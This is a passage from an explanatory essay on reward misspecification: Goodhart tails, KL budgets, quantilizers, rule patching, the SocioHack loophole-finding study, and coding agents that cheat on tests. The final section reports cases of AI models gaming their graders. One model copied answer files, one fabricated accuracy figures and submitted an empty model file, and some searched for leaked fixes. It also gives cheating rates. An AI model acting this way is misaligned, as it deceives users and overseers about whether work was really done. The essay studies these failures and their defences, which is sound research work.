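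That is strong evidence against anything like proportional growth. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because plain ln M accounted for 99.0 percent. When noise changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold reward, so the experiment shows how fast the achievable gain grows but not whether a budget of ln(pM) would have stopped the search in the right place. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, and human preferences may behave differently from a gold model's scores. Even so, ten times as much data would probably not support much more optimization.

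### Why the tails of the error matter

Step 2 of the proof relies on extreme values being very rare under a normal distribution. If the scores have heavy tails, the average of e^f is infinite and there is no ceiling.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a proxy as the true value plus an independent error and examines the options with the highest proxy scores. Further selection on the proxy can become useless, which the paper calls weak Goodhart, or harmful, which it calls strong Goodhart. It becomes harmful when, among the top scorers, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

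Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, the options that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.90, as do those that score above 2 or above 10. The chance of a larger exponential error shrinks by the same factor for every extra unit. Raising the threshold therefore doesn't change the mix of true values among the options that pass, which is a case of weak Goodhart.

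If the chance of an error larger than x is instead 1/x³, for any x above 1, the options that score above 2 have an average true value of 0.67, but those that score above 11 average only 0.52. Almost every option with a very high score got it from an enormous error, and good and bad options are about equally likely to have one. In this case, called strong Goodhart, harder selection loses what lighter selection gained.

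How selective one can be with a proxy depends heavily on the tails of its errors. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rules, if the errors have heavy tails, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal can be used to choose the top 14 percent of options, but no smaller a fraction. Choosing the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, a correlation of 0.99 stays useful down to about the top 1 in 50 billion.

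Whether goal and error are independent also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption. When both are normal and the goal varies more, the proxy becomes less informative among the top scorers, but the goal keeps rising even if the two are correlated. The paper calls this benign Goodhart. It also constructs a case in which large errors occur mainly where the true value is small. The average true value among options scoring above m then falls towards zero roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. At m = 10, the average is about 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.0001 when b is 5, so the lighter tail leads to a lower true value. This case is specially constructed, but it shows that checking the tails alone is not enough.

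### When a KL budget fails

A KL budget can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If the heavy tail comes from the errors and true quality is light-tailed, that policy may be no better than the base model.

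A policy can exploit a heavy-tailed proxy reward by very occasionally giving an extreme answer. Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above x is 1/x³, so one answer in 10¹⁸ has a reward above one million. A policy that gives such an answer once in 10,000 times, and otherwise copies the base model, raises the average proxy reward by about 100. The extreme answers are now 10¹⁴ times as likely. Their contribution to the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 32, multiplied by the 1 in 10,000 chance of giving one, so the total is about 0.003 nats. Choosing the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19 nats. If the rewards were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.003 nats could raise the average by at most 0.08 standard deviations.

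Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the KL penalty raises the true quality of the best policy without limit if error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

They then looked at the tails of two open reward models. One model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed for ordinary chatbot answers but were ambiguous for random text. The other model's rewards for random text looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for high-reward text, and the best they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would use about 13 nats of the budget and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The trick would therefore gain little on these two models. It might gain more on others, and a test of this kind can find a heavy tail more easily than it can rule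 one out. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist within the budget, not that training will find them. Developers can block the trick by capping the reward.

Best-of-n is safer here because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. With n = 1,000, an answer that the base model gives once in 10¹⁸ times turns up at most once in 10¹⁵. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the chance of a reward above x falls roughly as e^(−x^θ), the average reward from best-of-n grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). With a heavy tail of θ = 1/2, going from a thousand answers to a million multiplies this limit by 4, compared with 1.4 for a normal distribution. The result doesn't cover still heavier tails such as 1/x³. It also applies only to the proxy reward,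 so it doesn't guarantee good answers.

Zhang and colleagues propose limiting reinforcement learning with a Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence, because it penalizes large increases in probability much more. The once-in-10,000 trick that adds 0.003 nats of KL divergence adds 23 nats of Rényi divergence of order 2. In their experiments, they made a proxy's tails heavier by raising its scores to a power between 6 and 10. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties it rose and levelled off. The same happened when they trained a model to attack a reward model with nonsense text. But every run used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the stability may have come simply from a stronger penalty.

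### Quantilizers

The idea of capping how much more likely any action can become predates these experiments. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents one such design, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. The motivating example is a program told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash in the process if its goal didn't account for crashes.

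A quantilizer needs a proxy and a base distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions of competent people. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its base probability. Its guarantee takes three steps:

1. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer multiplies each of them by 1/q.
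2. All other actions get a probability of zero, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
3. Expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of probability times harm. If harm is never negative, the sum can grow by a factor of at most 1/q.

With q = 0.01, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution has at most a one-in-10,000 chance, even if every harmful action is in the top 1 percent. The designers don't need to know anything about the tails of the proxy error or which actions are harmful, so for a single choice the same margin holds for every possible proxy.

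A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base distribution. The table shows the highest probability that an event rare under the base distribution can reach under this quantilizer, under a plain KL budget of the same size, and under best-of-100.

| Limit on the search | Base chance of 1 in a million | Base chance of 1 in 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget of 4.6 nats | 38 percent | 12 percent |
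| Best of 100 answers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |

This protection also limits performance. If proxy scores are normally distributed, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 scores 2.7 standard deviations above average, while the best of a billion options would score about 6. A quantilizer at this setting is nearly useless for a task in which only one action in a billion is any good.

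The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people cause some harm in 1 percent of cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause it every time. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average error or decide how much risk to accept. They also worry that lowering q will appear to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. And if a quantilizer builds or modifies other systems, nothing in particular ensures that they will be quantilizers too.

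A base distribution can come from human demonstrations, a case Ryan Carey studied in a paper summarized in University of Cambridge's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019). If the demonstrations are good enough and the proxy overestimates performance, quantilizing has a better guarantee than plain imitation or full optimization. If the proxy underestimates performance, one of those two alternatives has the better guarantee.

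Repeated use weakens the bound further. A system that makes 10,000 separate choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, has a 63 percent chance of causing harm at least once. Under the base distribution, the chance would be 1 percent.

A quantilizer limits harm less effectively when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each of which people take independently 1 percent of the time, so they cause it once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that makes a fresh choice at each step with q = 0.01 can make each action 100 times more likely, and so take all three with certainty. Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps limits the probability of disaster to 1 in 10,000, but the designers then need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

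## Adding rules against a language model trained for reward

A quantilizer needs a distribution of actions that its designers already trust. Developers who lack one often take a simpler approach. They let the system optimize, watch for behaviour they dislike, and add a rule, called a patch, to forbid any exploit they find. The written boundary is then the list of patches, while the true boundary separates what the designers would accept from what they wouldn't.

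### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that patching tends to turn into a cycle. One of his examples is an AI whose objective is to make people happy:

1. Giving people heroin scores highest, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people heroin.
2. The AI's behaviour looks acceptable for a while, because the next-best strategy within its reach is harmless.
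3. The AI becomes more capable, and more strategies come within its reach. One of them uses a different drug with much the same effect, which the penalty doesn't cover.
4. The programmers add a penalty for that drug, and the cycle starts again.

The second drug is the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the option most like the forbidden one among those the prohibition does not cover. It is likely to score well because close variants of the forbidden strategy usually share whatever made that strategy score well.

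Widening a rule against an exploit doesn't remove the model's incentive to get as close to the exploit as the rule allows. Suppose an exploit earns 100 points, and its variants earn one point less for each unit of distance from it. Everything within 30 units is harmful, and honest work earns 60. If a rule forbids everything within 5 units, the best remaining option is just beyond 5 units and earns about 95. If the rule is widened to 20 units, the best option is just beyond 20 and earns about 80. The model still does harm in both cases, because reward rises towards the exploit and the rule doesn't cover all the harmful options. A rule ends the harm only if it covers all 30 units. Correcting the reward so that harmful options earn less than 60 would end it without any rule.

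A wide enough rule works, then, but the designers have to know how far the harm extends in every direction. Yudkowsky's argument applies when they can't know this, and it has three preconditions. First, the system must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that when one solution is blocked, it can find another. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of a bad strategy. In noughts and crosses, a designer can check every square and confirm that no other square works like the centre. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but checkmate defines winning exactly, so a strong chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches against bad moves.

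The word "poisonous" is simple, but the set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated shape. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, differs from methanol, which can blind or kill, by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. People who say "make me a drink, but nothing poisonous" rely on the listener already knowing roughly where that boundary is. Yudkowsky argued that "do this, but not in a way we would hate" relies on the listener in a similar way. It would be a complete instruction for a system that already had all the relevant human values, but a list of forbidden examples is unlikely to convey them.

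In an early case, around 1981, Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame tournament whose rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Its approach was to use warships as tenders and swap them with damaged ships at the front, which the rules allowed but players had hardly ever done. The organizers slowed swapping from 1982. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed, and one new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged so the fleet would stay agile. Firms similarly redesign products to satisfy the wording of a new law.

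A problem that patches have not fixed may still have a simple solution that nobody has found yet. Researchers in logic once spent years adding special cases to handle a simple pattern of reasoning, in which wet grass suggests rain, but less so once you learn that the sprinkler was on. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, then handled the pattern directly.

### Allowing only approved strategies

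Yudkowsky preferred to let the system choose only from strategies that people had approved, instead of from everything that no rule forbids. The approved strategies would be described in deliberately narrow categories.

An omission from a list of prohibitions leaves a harmful option open, and an optimizer will tend to find it, whereas an omission from a list of approvals only rules out a good option. Suppose 1,000 harmful strategies would outscore every harmless one. If designers forbid 990 of them, the system picks one of the remaining ten. If they instead approve only 500 strategies they have checked, no harmful strategy is available, provided the checks were right. The system can't leave the approved set however hard it searches, so the approved list is a uniform margin.

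Under this approach, the system can't use a method nobody has approved, though people want capable AI partly because it may find such methods. An approved category such as "medicines" also has the same irregular boundary as "poisonous", so it must stay close to examples that people have checked. As with quantilizers, designers also have to judge whole plans instead of single steps, because changing an address, resetting a password and transferring money are each routine but together can be theft.

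Allowing only approved strategies therefore suits work in which a familiar method is good enough. For other work, the designers have to decide how far a new method may depart from the approved ones, which means drawing a boundary again.

### Learning the pattern behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a system could learn what its patches have in common. He imagined a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. After its owner forbids breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. The robot would do better to infer what the patches are meant to prevent and stop breaking vases.

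The number of patches needed depends heavily on how general each one is. If strategies differ in 20 yes-or-no features and each patch forbids one exact combination, covering all the strategies takes more than a million patches. A patch that forbids one value of a single feature covers half of the strategies.

Armstrong meant the vases only as an illustration, but one could object that nobody would write such narrow patches. A shopkeeper whose grandchild breaks a white vase while sweeping would not expect the child to break a blue one next, and might teach a safer way to sweep. Armstrong hoped that a system could generalize much further, from patches about ordinary accidents to a rule nobody had given it, such as "don't imprison small children". However, another pattern may fit the patches just as well. People add patches when they notice something, so a system might learn to manipulate them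 or avoid being noticed.

A small experiment gives some support to the hopeful view. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave language models simple grid puzzles with a visible score and a hidden one that also counted safety. After each attempt, the model learned only which steps had been dangerous, not why. It then wrote rules for itself and tried again, for three rounds of three attempts.

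In one puzzle, the shortest route to the goal leaves a box permanently stuck in a corner. It scores 45 on the visible score and 35 on the hidden one, while a slightly longer route scores 43 on both. With the warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash typically settled on the longer route. One set of rules described certain squares as dangerous to enter from the north, which is more general than a list of forbidden moves. Without the warnings, the models reflected only on the visible score and kept to the shortest route.

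Reflecting on reward alone could make behaviour worse. In a boat-racing puzzle, Claude with a fixed prompt went the right way round and had a hidden score of 20. When it revised its own rules using only the visible score, the median hidden score fell to −10. The median visible score also fell, from 10 to −5, so this was more a failed attempt at an exploit than a successful one. The result is based on three runs.

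The warnings in these puzzles came from the hidden score, so they marked the true boundary correctly. Gallego also tested false alarms by having half of all safe steps trigger a warning. The hidden score fell by 15 percent on average, and by 59 percent in the puzzle where a supervisor was sometimes absent. But the noise never hid a real danger, and missed dangers are the errors that an optimizer can exploit. The models also learned only about hazards they had already met in the same small puzzle, which is much easier than inferring a rule about children from rules about vases.

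### Patching simulated regulations

A much larger experiment tested what happens when a model keeps training while the patches accumulate. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. To make the 32 historical systems, the researchers took real regulations in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic, with loopholes the researchers planted. The last 20 move the synthetic systems into invented worlds, so that a model can't rely on training data about real institutions.

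The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Its prompt described its role, the rules and how outcomes earned points, and asked for a high score. It did not mention loopholes. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model writes six strategies in plain language.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions each strategy involves, what they lead to in the simulated system and how many points result. The list of actions and their effects stays hidden from the model in training.
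3. A strategy that breaks a patch gets a reward of zero. Any other gets between 0 and 1 for its rank among the valid strategies in that round, plus 1 if it beats the best score so far or 0.5 if it doesn't. Training then makes the better-rewarded strategies more likely.
4. Gemini writes a patch for each successful exploit, and the patch joins the rules in the next prompt.

So even the worst strategy that obeys the letter of the rules earns more than any strategy that breaks a patch, and the reward doesn't measure whether a strategy respects the rules' purpose.

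After ten rounds, the researchers compared the model's 60 strategies for each rule system with the amendments they had removed. Recall is the share of those amendments for which the model found the matching loophole. Precision is the share of its strategies that matched one of the amendments. Three other methods were also limited to 60 strategies but did not train the model. Best-of-n generated all 60 at once, without giving the model any new patches. Iterative prompting added each new patch to the prompt. Evolutionary search combined and altered its best strategies.

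| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The percentages are consistent with ten amendments per historical rule system, which would mean training found 196 of 320 loopholes and best-of-n found 172. An untrained model could therefore have found most of what training found by writing many strategies. The model's pretraining data may also have described some of these loopholes, since the researchers took them from news reports, forums and policy documents.

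Iterative prompting is the fairest comparison for the effect of training, because it also adds a patch after each exploit. Training beat it by 18 percentage points on the historical rules, 5 on the synthetic ones and 1 on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues explain that each synthetic or fictional system has its planted weakness concentrated in one place, so little is left to find afterwards, whereas real regulations have weaknesses in many places. The best version of the model trained on the historical rules also beat models trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 points on both the synthetic and fictional sets, which suggests that it had learned something general about searching rules.

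The strategies were often broad. A single plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments that airlines' rules later needed. In the rules on generic drugs, the model's first patches matched a 2003 statute, the next ones matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. The researchers describe this order as a tendency, and it comes from one case.

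Four other open models, with up to 26 billion parameters, found between 46 and 52 percent of the historical loopholes. The models' own safeguards often led them to refuse when asked bluntly for a loophole, but almost never when asked for a high score. When asked to judge its own strategies, the main model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, called the high scores "totally unsurprising", because the tasks are mostly capability tests with some moral ambiguity added. That seems right. The model was doing what it was rewarded for, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would do the same against its instructions. Clark still expects automated systems to find and exploit weaknesses in many existing policies, which requires only the capability.

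### Larger penalties and longer runs

Many of the rule systems already had penalties. In the social media system, a post earned 1 point per 1,000 views, but a removed post subtracted 10 points and a suspended account subtracted 100. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0 to 20 and repeated the training on every historical rule system. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but recall stayed roughly flat, and the model still found most of the historical loopholes when penalties were 20 times their usual size.

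If a strategy gains 50 points and has a 10 percent chance of a 100-point penalty, it is worth 40 points on average. Multiplying the penalty by 20 lowers that to −150, so the model should drop the strategy. A strategy that gains 45 points and never triggers the penalty is still worth 45, however large the penalty is. Raising the penalty can therefore move the search from risky exploits to ones the penalty doesn't reach. A higher penalty works only if every harmful strategy has some chance of triggering it.

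On three of the historical rule systems, Liu and colleagues also tried to restrain the training itself. Without any defence, average recall was 0.70. Keeping the model close to its starting point with a KL penalty gave between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the strength of the penalty. Rewarding varied output gave between 0.63 and 0.73, and resetting the trained part of the model every three rounds gave 0.67. Making the model's output less random had the strongest effect, lowering recall to 0.57.

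With ten amendments per rule system, a fall from 0.70 to 0.57 means 17 loopholes instead of 21. With the other defences, the count differed by only one or two from the 21 without any defence, which may be noise. These defences limit how widely the model searches but don't change the rewards for exploits. An untrained model found over half the historical loopholes by sampling, so it isn't surprising that keeping a trained model near its starting point achieved so little.

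The researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five historical rule systems. The model found 219 distinct loopholes in total, and the rules gained 198 patches.

| Rule system | Distinct loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
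| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The patches had an effect. The highest scores came in the first half of each run, and in the final round no strategy passed the checks in four of the five systems. In the fifth, airline tickets, 17 percent passed. But new loopholes appeared throughout, and later strategies often adopted the language of the patches while keeping the same underlying mechanism. Many patches restricted what earned points but not the underlying mechanism, so the model could comply with the wording and keep using that mechanism. A final pass rate of zero could also mean that the patches had begun to block legitimate strategies.

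Gemini wrote those patches, so the long runs are evidence about patches written quickly by a model. A regulator who understood the mechanism might close it with one amendment. But human regulators also write narrow patches, and each of the historical rule systems needed several amendments.

Models produced the other measurements too. People checked 100 of Gemini's judgements about whether a strategy matched an amendment and agreed with 93, although two people working separately agreed with each other on only 83. The checkers also accepted about 90 percent of Gemini's judgements about which actions a strategy involved. The trained model might have learned to exploit Gemini's scoring rather than the rules. To test this, the researchers showed the policy model pairs of strategies and asked which would score higher. It was right 54 percent of the time, little better than guessing, which is some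 evidence that it had not learned to exploit the scoring.

The simulated outcomes are harder to check. In real institutions, courts, staff who use their judgement, and people who complain can all stop a strategy that complies with the written rules. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not estimate real damage. They also suggest that a government could run such a search on a draft law and have experts check the loopholes it finds before the law takes effect.

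### How much a safe objective has to specify

Patches add information about what the designers want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information would be enough. They study consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome, not how the system reached it. These objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they are risky for the same reason. In one of their hypothetical examples, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds.

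Their theorem concerns an objective that the designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment thoroughly and picks whatever scores highest. The result depends on three numbers:

- The threshold, V, is the lowest average true value that the designers would not call a catastrophe.
- The baseline, b, is roughly the true value that results when a very capable agent maximizes an objective unrelated to what the designers want. (It includes half a standard deviation as an allowance for variation.)
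- The attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest chance.

To keep the average true value at V or above, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the designers' preferences:

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bracket is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33. If the attainability is one in a million, multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

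A simplified case from the paper shows where the two factors come from. Each outcome is either safe (value 1) or unsafe (value 0), and 1 percent are safe. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the objective ranks highest. For the pick to be safe half the time instead of 1 percent of the time, the objective must contain at least 2.33 bits of information about that group. Since any group might be the attainable one, the objective must average that much per group, and because the values are independent, information about one group can't be reused for another.

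How hard it is to supply 2.3 million bits depends on the source. That much data is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as the largest set that Aouad and colleagues used. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so 2.3 million bits would take about 400,000 words. If each of the 58 patches in the drug-patent run were 300 characters long, together they would carry about 17,000 bits, less than 1 percent of the requirement.

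At an attainability of one in a million, the bound is demanding but not prohibitive. A large company could collect 2.3 million comparisons, and the text used to train language models contains far more than 400,000 words about what people want. But the bound is only a minimum, and meeting it doesn't make an objective safe.

The number of bits required grows in inverse proportion to attainability. If attainability is one in a trillion, the requirement is 2.3 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is too large to meet. For their coding agent, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify. The designers might need millions or billions of alternative outcomes in case their first choices prove unattainable.

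### What independent rewards assume

That argument depends heavily on the assumption that every outcome's value is independent of every other's. Under this assumption, learning that one outcome is terrible provides no information about a nearly identical one, so a patch could cover only the exact case it named. The theorem therefore assumes the worst version of Armstrong's vases problem.

Suppose each outcome includes the results of 100 coin flips that nobody controls. Then no exact outcome has an attainability above about 1 in 10³⁰, and with the same threshold and baseline, the bound exceeds 10³⁰ bits. The designers don't care how the coins land, so they can count outcomes that differ only in the flips as one. If they do, and the agent can reach at least one of the merged outcomes with certainty, the bound drops to 2.3 bits.

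Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows this kind of merging. It divides outcomes into groups whose members have the same value, keeps the groups independent of each other, and replaces the attainability of an outcome with that of a group. They argue that merging is unlikely to help much, because if the environment has no randomness and the outcomes in a group are all attainable or unattainable together, the group is no more attainable than a single outcome.

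But this reply excludes the coin flips. Whichever way the coins land, only some members of each merged group are attainable. The bound therefore depends on how many separate things the designers care about but can't be sure will be available. For an agent running a power grid, that number might be large, but it must be far smaller than the number of possible records. Nobody has measured it, so the theorem supports the conditional conclusion that if human preferences are irregular enough that examples generalize poorly, no practical list of examples or patches makes a fixed objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent.

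The theorem also assumes that good outcomes are no more or less likely to be attainable than bad ones. But people have built much of the world to make good outcomes easier to reach, through locks, laws and circuit breakers. A capable agent may be able to get round these protections, but where they hold, the designers need to specify less.

### Why limited capability can still be useful

The same model explains why weaker optimization of a poor objective can do some good. An agent that knows nothing about its environment does little harm. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, while a very capable robot that maximized a random objective might rearrange the world to suit that objective.

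Marklund and colleagues prove that a point between these extremes can beat both. The agent starts from a set of equally good uninformed policies and shifts its choice only slightly towards those the objective scores higher. However few bits of information the designers can supply, some objective within that limit, optimized with some small amount of pressure, gives a better result than no optimization. This requires only that some of the starting policies may really be better than others.

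Suppose two starting policies have true values of 0.6 and 0.4, so choosing between them at random averages 0.5. The objective scores each policy at its true value plus a large random error that averages zero. The better policy still scores higher slightly more than half the time, so a small shift towards the higher-scoring policy helps on average. If the agent multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales, the average value rises by about 0.01λ for small λ, or from 0.5 to 0.501 at λ = 0.1.

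That gain is tiny, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a larger one. It shows that a suitable objective exists, but not that the designers' objective is suitable or how strongly they can optimize it before it fails. They still have to find that limit by measurement or from a bound such as those for KL budgets and quantilizers.

The designers can also revise the objective as the agent works. Marklund and colleagues suggest that people give feedback during the work and that the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of, though their theorem does not cover these methods. In the simplified case with a million groups, designers who waited until they knew which group was attainable would have to describe only that one, so the minimum description would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Patching is a crude way of doing this, since each patch concerns a strategy that the system has reached. But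 a patch comes after the exploit, so it helps only if someone notices the harm and can still undo it. An agent that asked before trying a new strategy would avoid that delay, as long as it could tell which strategies were new in ways that mattered to the people it asked.

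## Coding agents that can cheat on their tests

Researchers trained the model in the SocioHack experiments to score highly in simulated rule systems, so finding loopholes was part of its task. Coding agents are better evidence of whether AI systems search the boundaries of their instructions during ordinary work.

A coding agent is a language model that reads a task, then runs commands and reads their results until it submits its work. An automatic test then checks the submission. The written boundary separates submissions that pass from those that fail, while the true boundary separates work that does what the user wanted from work that doesn't. Where the two differ, an agent can pass without doing the task. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking or specification gaming.

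*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes two cases. One task was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the nearby files, found one containing the grader's answers, and copied them out in two commands. Another task was to train a small prediction model and measure its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and worked out that the script looked for accuracy figures and a model file but never opened the file. It then made up plausible figures and submitted them with an empty model file. Its instructions had not mentioned grading or cheating, so it came across the weakness while working.

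### Cheating rates and what raises them

Thaman tested 13 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up slow programs. Every task could be solved without cheating. A grading program recalculated the right answers, and each run's log was searched for six kinds of exploit using fixed rules. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found that 47 were cheating. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no cheating.

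Each task had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and extra checks, but it left the same shortcuts open.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
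| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The typical honest solution grew from 12 commands to 23, and the cheating rate rose for all 13 models. Thaman concludes that agents tend to cheat when an exploit is simpler than honest work. If so, a test's safety margin is partly how much more effort cheating takes than honest work. A margin that is wide on an easy task can disappear on a hard one, even though the test hasn't changed.

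Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately in chains of three or four, and jumped at five. The jump probably occurs because the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. Longer chains also give an agent more chances to cheat, but that alone would produce a gradual rise.

Training also affects how often a model cheats. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but V3 was then trained mainly on examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated over 20 times as often. The models' later training differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

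In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The researchers tested the models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a customer service bot was supposed to invite every customer to rate it, and gaming meant leaving out the invitation more often when the customer was angry. In another, one of the tests for a coding problem required a wrong answer, so a program could pass every test only by giving that wrong answer.

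The second model gamed its task more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged about 300 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The larger effect in coding isn't surprising, because the training data included many math and code problems, but the effect also spread to tasks that looked quite different. Letting a model reason for longer raised the rate slightly on average, though it lowered the rate in at least one setting for every model.

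Agents may also keep looking for a shortcut that no longer exists. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight recent models 20 hard repair tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux. Gui cut off the network and removed all later versions of the code, so the models could not reach any copy of the official fix. Nearly every model still searched for one, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models tended to search on harder tasks. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might survive in the original copy of the code. It searched the project's history, the network and the rest of the disk, found nothing and went back to its own plan.

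Some of the searches that Gui counted, such as listing installed libraries, can be ordinary engineering, so the exact amount of cheating is uncertain. Gui also ran Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison, and it made such a search on only one task, where checking the installed packages was sensible for the work.

### Removing shortcuts and forbidding them

Thaman then made simple changes to harden the test environment, moving unnecessary files out of the agents' reach, protecting the grading scripts, checking outputs more strictly and verifying each step. Across all the models, the cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of tasks solved stayed at about 83 percent. The rules used to detect cheating recognize six kinds of exploit and can miss others, so the true rate after hardening may be higher. Thaman also expects the gains to shrink as models find subtler exploits.

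Instructions against cheating helped as well, but less reliably. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the exploit under study, the cheating rate fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Cheating nearly vanished in a sales setting, where a model could reach its quota by recording invalid sales, but it fell much less on the coding problems with a wrong test. The researchers point out that they knew which exploit to forbid, whereas a developer often wouldn't.

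They also gave models a way out of impossible tasks, such as a command for giving up on a coding problem. This sharply reduced cheating in models from OpenAI and xAI, but made no difference or slightly increased it in the other models.

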